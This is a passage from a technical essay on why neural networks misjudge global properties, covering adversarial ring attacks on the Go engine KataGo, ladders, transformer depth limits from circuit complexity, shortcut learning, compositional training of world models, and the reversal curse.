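Tseng and colleagues tested it by training a Go engine that used a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, instead of convolutional layers. The transformer divides the board into two-by-two patches of points and treats each patch as a token. The engine learned entirely from self-play. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

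The original adversary, which had not trained against the new engine, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but surprising for a player that amateurs beat. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, still by using circular groups. The engine also misjudged these groups on an 11-by-11 board, where information has much less distance to travel. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter wrote "looks like I was wrong" about their earlier suspicion that convolutions were inherently vulnerable.

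This result rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but other parts of Wu's explanation could still be right. A transformer could also learn to add up liberties without tracking which ones it had counted, if that were easier and nearly always right. The test was also small, since training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo's 2022 network. The final adversary needed 409 more GPU-days than the original one. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

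Ju and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks so that it can pick up local shapes and then compare distant parts of the board. They trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, and the other replaced three of these with transformer blocks.

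The test games started from positions in 24 published games between the original adversary and KataGo, at points where the ring already existed. Each position was played 30 times, for 720 games per network. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. The two networks differed much less in overall strength. Against the same set of older KataGo networks, the convolutional network won 53.6% of games and ResTNet won 60.9%, so overall strength alone probably doesn't explain why ResTNet resisted the adversary better.

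Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of these games, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. The mean squared error for the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. A network that predicted zero everywhere, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. On average, then, the convolutional network was confidently wrong, and ResTNet did no better than predicting zero. But ResTNet may have been right about most points. A network that was certain every time and wrong on 27% of the points would also score about 1.07, which would fit with ResTNet losing about a quarter of the games.

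ResTNet's lower loss rate is weaker evidence of a repair than it looks, because the adversary had never trained against it. The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies and had not been adapted to find rings that ResTNet in particular misjudges. The vision transformer and the ring-trained KataGo both did very well against the same adversary before it was retrained, but lost roughly half or more of their games once it had trained against them. Both also did better than ResTNet against the unretrained adversary, though only ResTNet's games began with the ring already on the board.

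The positions could also favour ResTNet because they came from games that the adversary had played against a convolutional network, and another convolutional network is especially likely to make the same mistakes. The published margins of error, about three percentage points, treat the 720 games as independent, but the games began from only 24 positions and so contain less information than 720 independent games would. The gap is still too large to dismiss on these grounds, and mixing in attention probably helps with known rings. Testing against a newly trained adversary would show whether it helps with unknown ones.

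### Ladders

Ladders, the diagonal chases that many engines misread, also test whether an engine can take in the whole position. Each pair of moves repeats the same situation one step further along. The chase ends when the fleeing group reaches the edge and dies, or reaches a friendly stone and escapes. The moves are nearly forced, but there may be dozens of them.

Ladders are a useful comparison because, unlike rings, they come up all the time. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 of them from an online Go server, half ending in escape and half in capture. They froze their two networks and trained a small add-on to predict the outcome from the information already inside each network. On 166,500 separate test positions, it was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for ResTNet. (Hesitant predictions counted as wrong, so a guesser could have scored below 50%.)

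A lack of examples is unlikely to explain the difficulty with ladders, and adding attention made a large difference. Convolution may therefore make it harder to judge the whole board, even though a network without convolution also misjudges rings. But ladders and rings might be hard for different reasons, since reading a ladder means following a long sequence of future moves, while a ring's shape is already on the board.

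KataGo needs neither method for ladders, because its hand-written code reads them out. Writing similar code for rings would be much harder. A program can easily check whether a group forms a ring, but to judge the fight it would have to handle all the combinations that Wu lists.

### Learning from games against itself

Tseng and colleagues argue that self-play is a likely remaining cause now that convolution has been ruled out. In self-play, KataGo trains against an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither will do much to capture it. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm their evaluation.

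Theory gives a reason to expect better from self-play. In games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy called a Nash equilibrium never loses on average to any opponent. Some idealized forms of self-play provably converge to it. In one, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play.

Practical self-play has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always learns to beat its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the last, but any opponent who knows the player's current choice can still beat it. Earlier researchers had argued that real games lose most of this circularity at high levels of skill. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is a clear exception.

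A commenter in the 2023 discussion combined this with Wu's theory, suggesting that if a convolutional network can't recognize rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in the top left corner, where the adversary keeps building them. The adversary would then switch to the top right, and the network would learn to avoid rings there but forget what it had learned about the top left. This cycle could repeat around the board indefinitely.

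The nine-round experiment produced part of this pattern. The adversaries kept finding new kinds of rings, but the network didn't forget the old ones. With at least 16 visits per move, each version usually beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. It lost to the next adversary because the new ring was different enough from all the earlier ones.

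Self-play also can't be the only source of the fault. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games without self-play, yet it lost about 70% of its games from ring positions. Human games also contain few rings, so the simplest explanation is that self-play matters mainly because it produces so few of them. A network that learns from any source with the same gap is likely to have the same weakness.

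If that is right, the remedy is to train against more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that maintain a population of strategies, or DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. They didn't try either in Go, so there is still no direct test of whether different training would remove the weakness.

### KataGo in 2026

In the interview published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Adding examples by hand handles most cases, but the remaining combinations will include a ring so large and unusual that the network misjudges it. He says nobody knows a reliable way to prevent this.

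Both statements can be true because an adversary doesn't choose positions at random. KataGo could judge 99% of rings correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that had learned to build the rings it misjudges. The repair is probably good enough for reviewing ordinary games, but it would be a poor reason to expect KataGo to beat a newly trained adversary.

KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. According to its training log, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run received its first ones on 25 August, with self-play due to switch to them shortly afterwards. In September the developers wrote that training was going well but that the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in the training process. Even so, by November the highest-rated network in the run was a transformer.

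That rating is little evidence of how the new networks handle rings, because it comes from games against other KataGo networks, none of which is designed to exploit them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no figures and doesn't mention rings. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks on rings, using either the old positions or a new adversary.

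They have advantages over the vision transformer that lost in 2024, since they are part of a far larger training effort and the run's games include years of ring positions. They will probably do well against the original adversary. But earlier versions of KataGo with ring training also did well against it, and they lost to a new adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained.

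## Can a neural network of fixed depth compute a global property?

The networks in Go engines may be unable to work out whether a chain of stones closes on itself, no matter how long they train, or they may be able to but haven't learned a method that works. Computer scientists have studied the first possibility since the 1960s through the closely related problem of deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

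### Detectors that see only a part

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analyzed the perceptron, one of the earliest kinds of neural network. It has many detectors, each of which covers part of a picture and outputs yes or no. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that if each detector covers only a region of limited diameter, no choice of weights will let the perceptron correctly determine, for every figure, whether it is connected.

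The proof needs only four figures, which can be drawn with three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate and the figure is disconnected. Moving just one stroke down, whether the left or the right, connects all three lines. Moving both down disconnects the figure again, because the top line is now separate.

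If the lines are long enough, no detector can cover both ends. Suppose the figure with both strokes up scores −1, and a score above zero means "connected". Moving the left stroke changes only the outputs of detectors near the left end, and it has to bring the total above zero, say by adding 3. Moving the right stroke has to do the same at the other end, say by also adding 3. When both strokes move, the detectors at each end get the same input as when only that end's stroke moved, so the total is −1 + 3 + 3 = 5, and the perceptron classifies a disconnected figure as connected. Other numbers don't help, because if each change is large enough to cross the threshold alone, the two together will also cross it.

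Letting the detectors look at scattered points instead of a small area doesn't help either. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had shown that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to tell whether a figure is connected in pictures of every size. They used a grid in which every other row is completely filled, so the figure is connected only if each row in between has at least one filled square. With m such in-between rows, each 4m² squares long, some detector has to look at at least m squares. By contrast, three points per detector are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, since a detector can check whether the midpoint between two points of the figure also belongs to it.

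These theorems apply to a single layer of detectors followed by a single vote. KataGo's network and transformers have many layers, so what one layer finds in one place can affect what the next layer does elsewhere. A person can test whether a figure is connected by tracing paths through it one step at a time. Minsky and Papert also asked how much of this work a machine could do at once and what resources that would require, and this question does apply to deeper networks.

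### Following a path

Suppose a neural network has to find out whether two points are connected, and the path between them has 16 links. If each layer can extend the search by one link, this takes 16 layers. Repeated doubling is much faster. The network first finds all pairs of points at most two links apart. Joining two such stretches gives the pairs at most four links apart, then eight, then 16, so a path of 16 links takes four rounds and a path of 1,000 links takes ten.

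To write this as a rule, let B(r, i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^r links leads from i to j. Then

B(r + 1, i, j) is true if, for some point k, both B(r, i, k) and B(r, k, j) are true.

The method saves time by doing more work in parallel. The useful intermediate points aren't known in advance, so the method tries every possible k for every pair of points. On the 361 points of a Go board, nine rounds replace as many as 360 single steps, but each round checks about 47 million combinations.

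Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out this procedure. Their construction uses 18 layers for setting up and reading off the answer, plus two for each round of doubling. A transformer with 32 layers can therefore handle any network of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 2.1 billion. A Go board would need 36 layers. They call the 80-layer limit practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or about 10^28 tokens for 2.1 billion points.

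Depth has a similar effect on other ways of searching a network of points, such as depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), the distance a transformer can look ahead in depth-first search grows exponentially with its number of layers.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

If the required depth grows with the size of the problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers should eventually fail. Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. These circuits may also use majority gates, which output yes if more than half their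 inputs are yes, but the number of gates can't grow faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if its numbers have around log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. The main obstacle is attention, which adds up contributions from all n tokens at once. Circuits with majority gates can do this at a fixed depth, so they can simulate each transformer layer with a fixed number of gate layers. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real system uses.

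Making a transformer wider or giving it more blank tokens can't take it beyond TC⁰ as long as the additions grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes blank tokens as extra workspace, whereas running the same layers repeatedly adds sequential steps, which can take a transformer beyond TC⁰.

Connectivity probably lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls this a common conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that it is unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length. If it did, connectivity would be in TC⁰ too. So the usual claim that fixed-depth transformers can't decide connectivity on arbitrarily large inputs is well supported but depends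 on that conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether depth matters this much in trained networks. The task was to track the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles, which is probably also outside TC⁰. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers and recorded how many shuffles each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about five more layers. In a six-layer network, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. For this task at least, the trained networks' performance closely matched the theory.

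### Composing two functions

Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, f(g(John)), where g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that one layer of attention can't do this reliably if the lists are long enough.

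The proof imagines three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send the whole list of professions. For n people and n possible professions, the list takes n log₂ n bits.

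In a transformer, the token for John is in Xavier's position. A layer has several attention heads, each of which gives that token a weighted average over the prompt. The list of professions can influence this average only through d + 1 numbers per head, where d is the length of the head's output. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer can't always be right if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

With 32 heads, outputs of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048. The theorem then sets no minimum error rate for lists of up to about 5,300 people. For random lists of 10,000 people, the error rate must be at least 17%.

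A second layer removes this obstacle, since the first can fetch Helen's name and the second her profession. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that longer compositions pose the same obstacle for deeper transformers. In their task, a prompt describes L functions to be applied in sequence, but it gives the last function first. A small transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task, while one with L layers can't unless its size grows as a power of the prompt length. The order matters because in models that write text, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Without that restriction, about log L layers are enough.

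The theorem proves a separation between L and L + 1 layers, but it doesn't apply at ordinary sizes. It requires H × d × p to be at most n raised to the power 1/2^(4L). For two layers with the same heads as before, the prompt would need at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with 1,234 digits.

### What written steps and search add

A chain of thought gives a transformer more sequential steps without adding layers, because generating each new token takes another pass through the whole network. Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer transformer can solve their task if it writes down L intermediate results.

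Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results on how much a transformer gains from writing out a given number of steps. The results all assume a fixed number of layers and a precision of around log n bits, and those in the last two rows also assume a simplified form of attention.

| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
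| About n | All that take linear time, none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

In theory, a network therefore gains little from writing out a few steps but a lot from writing out many. About n steps are enough for the shuffling task, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

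Writing down each point on a path takes more time and gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A path of 360 links takes 360 steps, and each step can start only after the previous one ends. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has less than a 3% chance of reaching the end without a mistake. Repeated doubling inside the network would take nine rounds to follow the same path.

Search also adds sequential steps. A Go engine that plays out an attack in its search eventually reaches a position where the ring has one liberty left, and the danger is obvious without tracing the whole ring. This is probably why KataGo's estimate often drops sharply just before the capture. But this only works if the engine searches the right line far enough ahead, and KataGo sometimes failed to find a winning move even when it searched a billion positions.

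### Working on a draft that can change

In ordinary text generation, including chains of thought, a model can only add to what it has already written. It can write that an earlier step was wrong, but the wrong step stays in its input. This is a drawback in puzzles where many conditions must hold at once, because an entry that fits the first few clues may conflict with a later one.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, using LLaDA, an open diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. LLaDA starts from a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It normally keeps only the prediction with the highest confidence, predicts the remaining blanks again, and repeats until none are left. Any entry can become a blank again, so the model can revise any part of its answer.

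The researchers used mean confidence to decide when to revise. This was the probability of the model's top entry for each blank, averaged over all the blanks. If confidence was too low late in the first attempt, the model started again more carefully. When a new entry lowered mean confidence, the program removed it and tried up to five candidates for each blank, looking three entries ahead each time.

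They tested this on hard logic-grid puzzles, where a set of clues fixes who owns what, and on rosters that assign nurses to shifts. The third task was to find the shortest schedule for jobs that share machines. They had fine-tuned LLaDA on 30,000 task-specific examples, and they used the same fine-tuned model with and without the new procedure:

| Task | Standard | With the new procedure |
|---|---|---|
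| Logic grids | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Nurse rosters | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| Job schedules | 70.0% | 80.2% |

The gain on job schedules isn't evidence that revision helps, because the program generated ten complete schedules whenever confidence was low and kept the shortest valid one. The logic grids are a better test. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as LLaDA but writes from left to right, solved 34.6% of them after the same fine-tuning. Letting it try again after a program identified exactly which clues it had violated raised this only to 36.6%. But most of the gap between the two models was there before LLaDA revised anything, so filling in the grid in any order, with every blank in view, seems to have helped more than revision did.

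Revision doesn't always help. On the nurse rosters, applying the procedure to every problem instead of only the doubtful ones cut accuracy to 57.4%, well below the standard method's. On the logic grids, the selective version averaged 129 passes through the model per puzzle, compared with 35 for the standard method.

Jeon and colleagues also compared their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, which scored 73.2% on the logic grids and 77.0% on the job schedules. GPT-5.4 did better on the rosters. They only prompted GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, while LLaDA had trained on thousands of similar puzzles. The comparison therefore shows how well a small specialized model can do, but not that revisable drafts beat chains of thought in general.

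They also give a mathematical reason to trust mean confidence. If the model's probabilities are accurate, high confidence means that a typical completion of the draft is almost as good as the best one still available. But if an early mistake has already ruled out every correct answer, the best completion still available is wrong. The probabilities may also be wrong. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% while its ring was doomed, and a procedure that revises only when confidence drops would not have revised that estimate.

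### From theorems to real boards and questions

The circuit bounds describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a standard Go board has 361 points. The number of possible positions is finite, so a large enough shallow network could in principle store the right answer for every one. Such a network would be impractically large, but the 36-layer construction shows that tracing connections on a full board doesn't require extraordinary depth. Judging a ring also involves working out future moves, which the construction doesn't cover. Still, the attention-based Go engine misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, so a lack of depth is unlikely to be the main explanation.

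Depth is an even less likely explanation for mistakes on two-step questions, because following two links takes only one round of doubling. The theorems also assume that the prompt spells out both functions, whereas a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country has to recall the facts from training. Peng and colleagues note that some earlier impossibility results apply only to unrealistically long inputs. One concerned determining whether a phrase contains an even number of negations, and other researchers later showed that transformers can do this reliably at any practical length.

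Small experiments on connectivity give the clearest evidence that a neural network can fail at a task it is capable of computing. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs. But when the 20 points formed two separate chains of ten, they almost never got all the connections right.

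Two layers can cover the nine links in each chain. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle connected points up to 3^L links apart, because each layer can join three stretches of path instead of two, which triples the reach. Ordinary two-layer transformers had the same nine-link limit in their tests.

The trained transformers relied partly on how many links each point had, which usually gives the right answer in random networks. Adding layers didn't fix this. But when Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer design only on networks where no connected points were more than nine links apart, it learned to handle the chains too.

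## Why does training settle on local rules?

The transformers that Ye and colleagues trained had enough layers for the task but still relied partly on counting links. Training reduces a network's loss, which is its average error on the training examples. When a shortcut and a correct rule agree on nearly every example, their losses are almost equal, and the network usually learns whichever is easier.

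Suppose the correct rule is always right, the cheap rule is wrong on a fraction ε of the examples, and each mistake costs ℓ. Then

loss of cheap rule − loss of correct rule = ε × ℓ

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of Go games, so ε is tiny for liberty counts. He suspects that KataGo keeps a running total, which takes less memory than counting each empty point once and gives the same result unless a group loops back on itself. In the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, where he posts as lightvector, he adds that KataGo can miscount and still often judge a ring's survival correctly, because many rings have enough liberties or eyes to live anyway.

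The order in which networks learn also favours the simple rule. According to *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), networks that start with small initial weights first learn the patterns that explain most of the variation in their data. Even after long training, they perform clearly worse on exceptions than on cases that follow the rule. Progress on rare exceptions can also reverse temporarily. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), a network with only 2.5% exceptions in its training data moved toward the right answers for them, slid back toward the general rule, and eventually recovered. With 40% exceptions, the reversal almost disappeared.

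### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions rather than their appearance.

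A test drawn from the same source as the training data can't reveal which rule a network has learned, since both rules pass it. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting more data rarely helps, because a larger dataset usually contains the same regularities. A million more photographs of cows would still show most of them on grass. Which rule is easiest to learn depends on the network's design as well as the data. A convolutional network, for instance, would have had trouble using location to tell the stars from the moons.

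*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) summarizes later work, which found that a network's choice of feature depends on both how reliably the feature predicts the answer and how easily the network can extract it from the input. Chou and Hoang's own experiment shows that a network doesn't always settle on a strong shortcut. They trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. The table gives the share of 30 training runs in which the network learned the true rule well enough to correctly answer all 2,048 examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

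| Training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer networks behaved as the simple account predicts, and the two-layer networks did the opposite. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has mastered the examples that fit the shortcut, those examples stop influencing training, so the remaining 10% dominate and a network with enough capacity reorganizes to fit them. They haven't tested this mechanism by intervening on it. A run counted as a success if it reached a perfect score at any check during training, and with a stronger penalty on large settings, 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back to the shortcut. Still, the results show that exceptions can make a network abandon a shortcut if it has enough capacity and sees enough of them. Exceptions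 made up 10% of the examples here, a hundred times Wu's upper estimate for rings.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. For example, a parity automaton reads zeros and ones and switches between "even" and "odd" each time it reads a one. Simulating it one symbol at a time takes 100 steps for 100 symbols. A transformer with a few layers has to compress those steps, and Liu and colleagues call any such compressed solution a shortcut, even if it is exactly right.

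Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton. But on parity, accuracy fell when a sequence contained an unusual number of ones. The network probably adds up all the ones at once and then looks up whether the total is even, so it has to learn the answer for each total separately. In 100 random zeros and ones, the total is nearly always between 35 and 65, so other totals rarely appear in training. When they trained transformers to write out each state and attend mainly to recent symbols, accuracy stayed perfect on unusual totals and on longer sequences.

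In the connectivity experiments, examples that were too hard for the network strengthened the bad rule. Ye and colleagues proved, for their simplified transformer, that training on paths short enough for it to handle favours tracing links, while too many longer paths favour counting links. The network can't get the longer paths right by tracing, but it can lower its loss on them by predicting that two points with many links are connected. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) suggests that networks learn connectivity easily when a simple rule is correct. In a grid whose links all run up or to the right, comparing two points' coordinates is enough to tell whether one can be reached from the other. No single coordinate is enough to tell this in a graph made of several separate chains.

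### Worlds with an unstated constraint

In all these cases, the shortcut gets at least some training examples wrong. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which a network can fit every training example perfectly without learning the rule that connects them.

Their artificial worlds consist of states and actions. From any state, each action leads to exactly one state, and this move is called a transition. In their simplest illustration, the states are four directions, numbered 0 to 3, and the actions are quarter turns left (L) and right (R). A constraint is an equation between sequences of actions that holds from every starting state. For example, turning left and then right always leads back to the start, so LR = 1, where 1 means "no change".

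Suppose a model sees during training that L leads from state 2 to state 1. If R undoes L, then R must lead from state 1 to state 2, even if the model has never seen that transition. To infer this, the model has to work out from many other pairs of transitions that R undoes L everywhere, then apply that rule to the unseen case.

The main experiments used worlds of 1,024 states with randomly arranged transitions, so the answer couldn't be guessed from a state's number. Detkov and Thomson withheld 10% of one action's transitions, all of which could be deduced from the remaining transitions. They trained four kinds of network, including transformers, on paths of two actions, and never stated the constraint.

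The experiment compared two ways of training on the same paths. In next-state training, the model predicts the middle state from the starting state and first action. It is then shown the true middle state and the second action, and predicts the end state. In compositional training, the model predicts the same two states but is never shown the true middle state, so it has to work out the end state from the starting state and both actions. Both kinds of model were then tested on predicting where one action leads from one state. The table averages the results over the four kinds of network.

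| Constraint | Meaning | Next-state training | Compositional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | R undoes L | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Commutativity | Two actions can swap order | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Composition | A then B equals C | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Periodicity | A four times leads back to the start | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Copy | A and B do the same thing | 100% | 100% |

On the first three constraints, compositional training averaged 96%, while next-state training averaged under 1%, about what guessing would give. Both methods fitted the training transitions. After 1,200 steps of compositional training, a transformer in the inverse world had learned all the transitions it saw. It needed about 16,000 steps to get half the withheld ones right, so stopping once the loss looked good would have missed the improvement.

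In 64% of their errors, next-state models named the state that the other action leads to. In the inverse world, for example, a model would answer that a right turn leads where a left turn leads. The models treated the two actions as copies of each other, although the training transitions contradict this at almost every state. Copying also accounted for 36% of the errors of compositionally trained models.

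### Why hiding the middle state helps

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a linear model that represents each state s as a list of numbers x_s and each action a as a matrix M_a. A final matrix U turns the product M_a x_s into the model's prediction for action a in state s, which is U M_a x_s.

Suppose a path starts at state s and takes action a, then b. If the model isn't given the middle state, it predicts the end state as U M_b M_a x_s. For another path that starts at that middle state, written a(s), and takes b, the prediction is U M_b x_a(s). Both predictions must give the same state. This encourages the model to make M_a x_s equal to x_a(s), so that it represents a state the same way whether a path arrives there or starts there.

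If it does, the constraint follows. For every state u from which the model has seen L lead out and R lead back, M_R M_L x_u = x_u. More than 900 of the 1,024 states qualify, while each x has only 32 numbers, so this will normally hold for any list of numbers. In other words, M_R M_L is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Now suppose the missing transition is R from s to t, and the model has seen L lead from t to s. Then x_s = M_L x_t, and

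M_R x_s = M_R M_L x_t = x_t

which is the right answer.

Next-state training has no such effect, because it fits only the single steps U M_a x_s. If we replace every M_a with G M_a and U with U G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, every prediction stays the same. But M_R M_L becomes G M_R G M_L, which need not be the identity. The training loss is therefore the same for a model in which R undoes L and for one in which it doesn't.

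Results from trained linear models support this. The match between M_R M_L and the identity (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.87 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. The linear models also succeeded and failed on the same constraints as the full networks. This explanation is unusually complete, but it describes what the loss encourages, which doesn't guarantee what any particular network will learn.

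The exception is periodicity, where compositional training failed even with paths long enough to go all the way around the cycle and ten times as much training. Detkov and Thomson traced the failure to an unrelated second action in their periodic worlds, which shuffled the states arbitrarily. A consistent representation of both actions would need more than a thousand dimensions, far more than the models had. When the second action did nothing, a transformer trained on paths of four actions recovered 99.3% of the missing transitions. The failure has a different cause from the one involving rings in Go, although the withheld transition also closes a loop.

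### Scanned homes and family trees

Real environments have constraints too, though they hold less exactly. A step left followed by a step right leads back to the same place, unless a wall blocks one of them. Detkov and Thomson trained models with 174 million parameters (adjustable settings) to predict what a camera would see as it moved through scans of 12 real homes. On withheld views, the models averaged 66% with compositional training and 13% with next-state training. When numbered positions replaced the pictures, the averages were 69% and 6%. In that version, models with compositional training scored 87% to 100% on constraints that involved turning, but only 22% on the constraint that a step forward and a step right lead to the same place in either order.

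Planning with a model's wrong predictions can be less reliable than planning without predictions. When a search program planned routes through one home using the next-state model's predictions, it failed to reach 40% of the test goals. A planner that used only the transitions seen in training failed to reach 4%.

To test language models, Detkov and Thomson took family relations from Wikidata, a public database, and gave the people new names so the models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. They fine-tuned models on sentences that either named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") or left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). They then asked who people's grandparents were, which the training text had never stated in those words. In the largest version, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on encyclopedia-style articles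 about up to 4,086 people. The models averaged 81% when the articles left out the middle person and no more than 0.6% when the articles named her.

The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has read who someone's mother's father was needs only to recognize "maternal grandfather" as another way of saying it. In the artificial composition world, removing the paths that helped in this way cut accuracy from 92% to 50%. The near-zero score is more striking, because those articles contained both links, often in the same sentence. The question would have been easy if the prompt had supplied both facts, but the experiment tests whether a model can combine facts it has to recall from training, which is a different ability.

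Neither phrasing taught the models that a parent's child can be the person they started from, because parents often have several children and going up and back down the tree may lead to a sibling. In artificial family trees, compositional training scored 99% when every parent had one child, 63% when a tenth of parents had a second child, and 3% or less when at least three quarters did. Adding random false facts had a similar effect. Many everyday regularities have exceptions, which may limit the method more than model size does.

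### How far a consequence travels

The withheld transitions discussed so far all follow directly from transitions in the training data. Others take several rounds of inference, and Detkov and Thomson call the number of rounds the proof depth. Suppose actions F and R give the same result in either order, and the training data shows F leading from state 1 to 0, R from 0 to 2, and R from 1 to 3. Then F must lead from 3 to 2, and this transition has depth one. A transition has depth two if working it out requires a withheld transition of depth one.

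With paths of two actions, transformers trained compositionally scored 95% at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four, and did no better than chance beyond that. If each round succeeded independently 95% of the time, the score at depth two would be about 90%, so compounding error explains little of the drop. Paths of three actions raised the score at depth two to about 92%, but even with paths of four, the score on the deepest transitions was only about 20%.

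The models also learned the transitions in order of depth, and each of the first four depths took about twice as long as the one before. Only 3% of their correct answers came before they had learned the missing transitions those answers depend on, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled those dependencies. This suggests that the models build up the consequences of a constraint one round at a time during training.

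### The reversal curse

The best-known case in language models is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. In Detkov and Thomson's example, a model that learns that Tom's parent is Mary fails to learn that Mary's child is Tom. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes this partly to the direction of training. Learning to predict each next word trains the model to produce "Mary" after "Tom", but that sentence doesn't train it to produce "Tom" after "Mary". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, the parameters that would store the reverse fact stay at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

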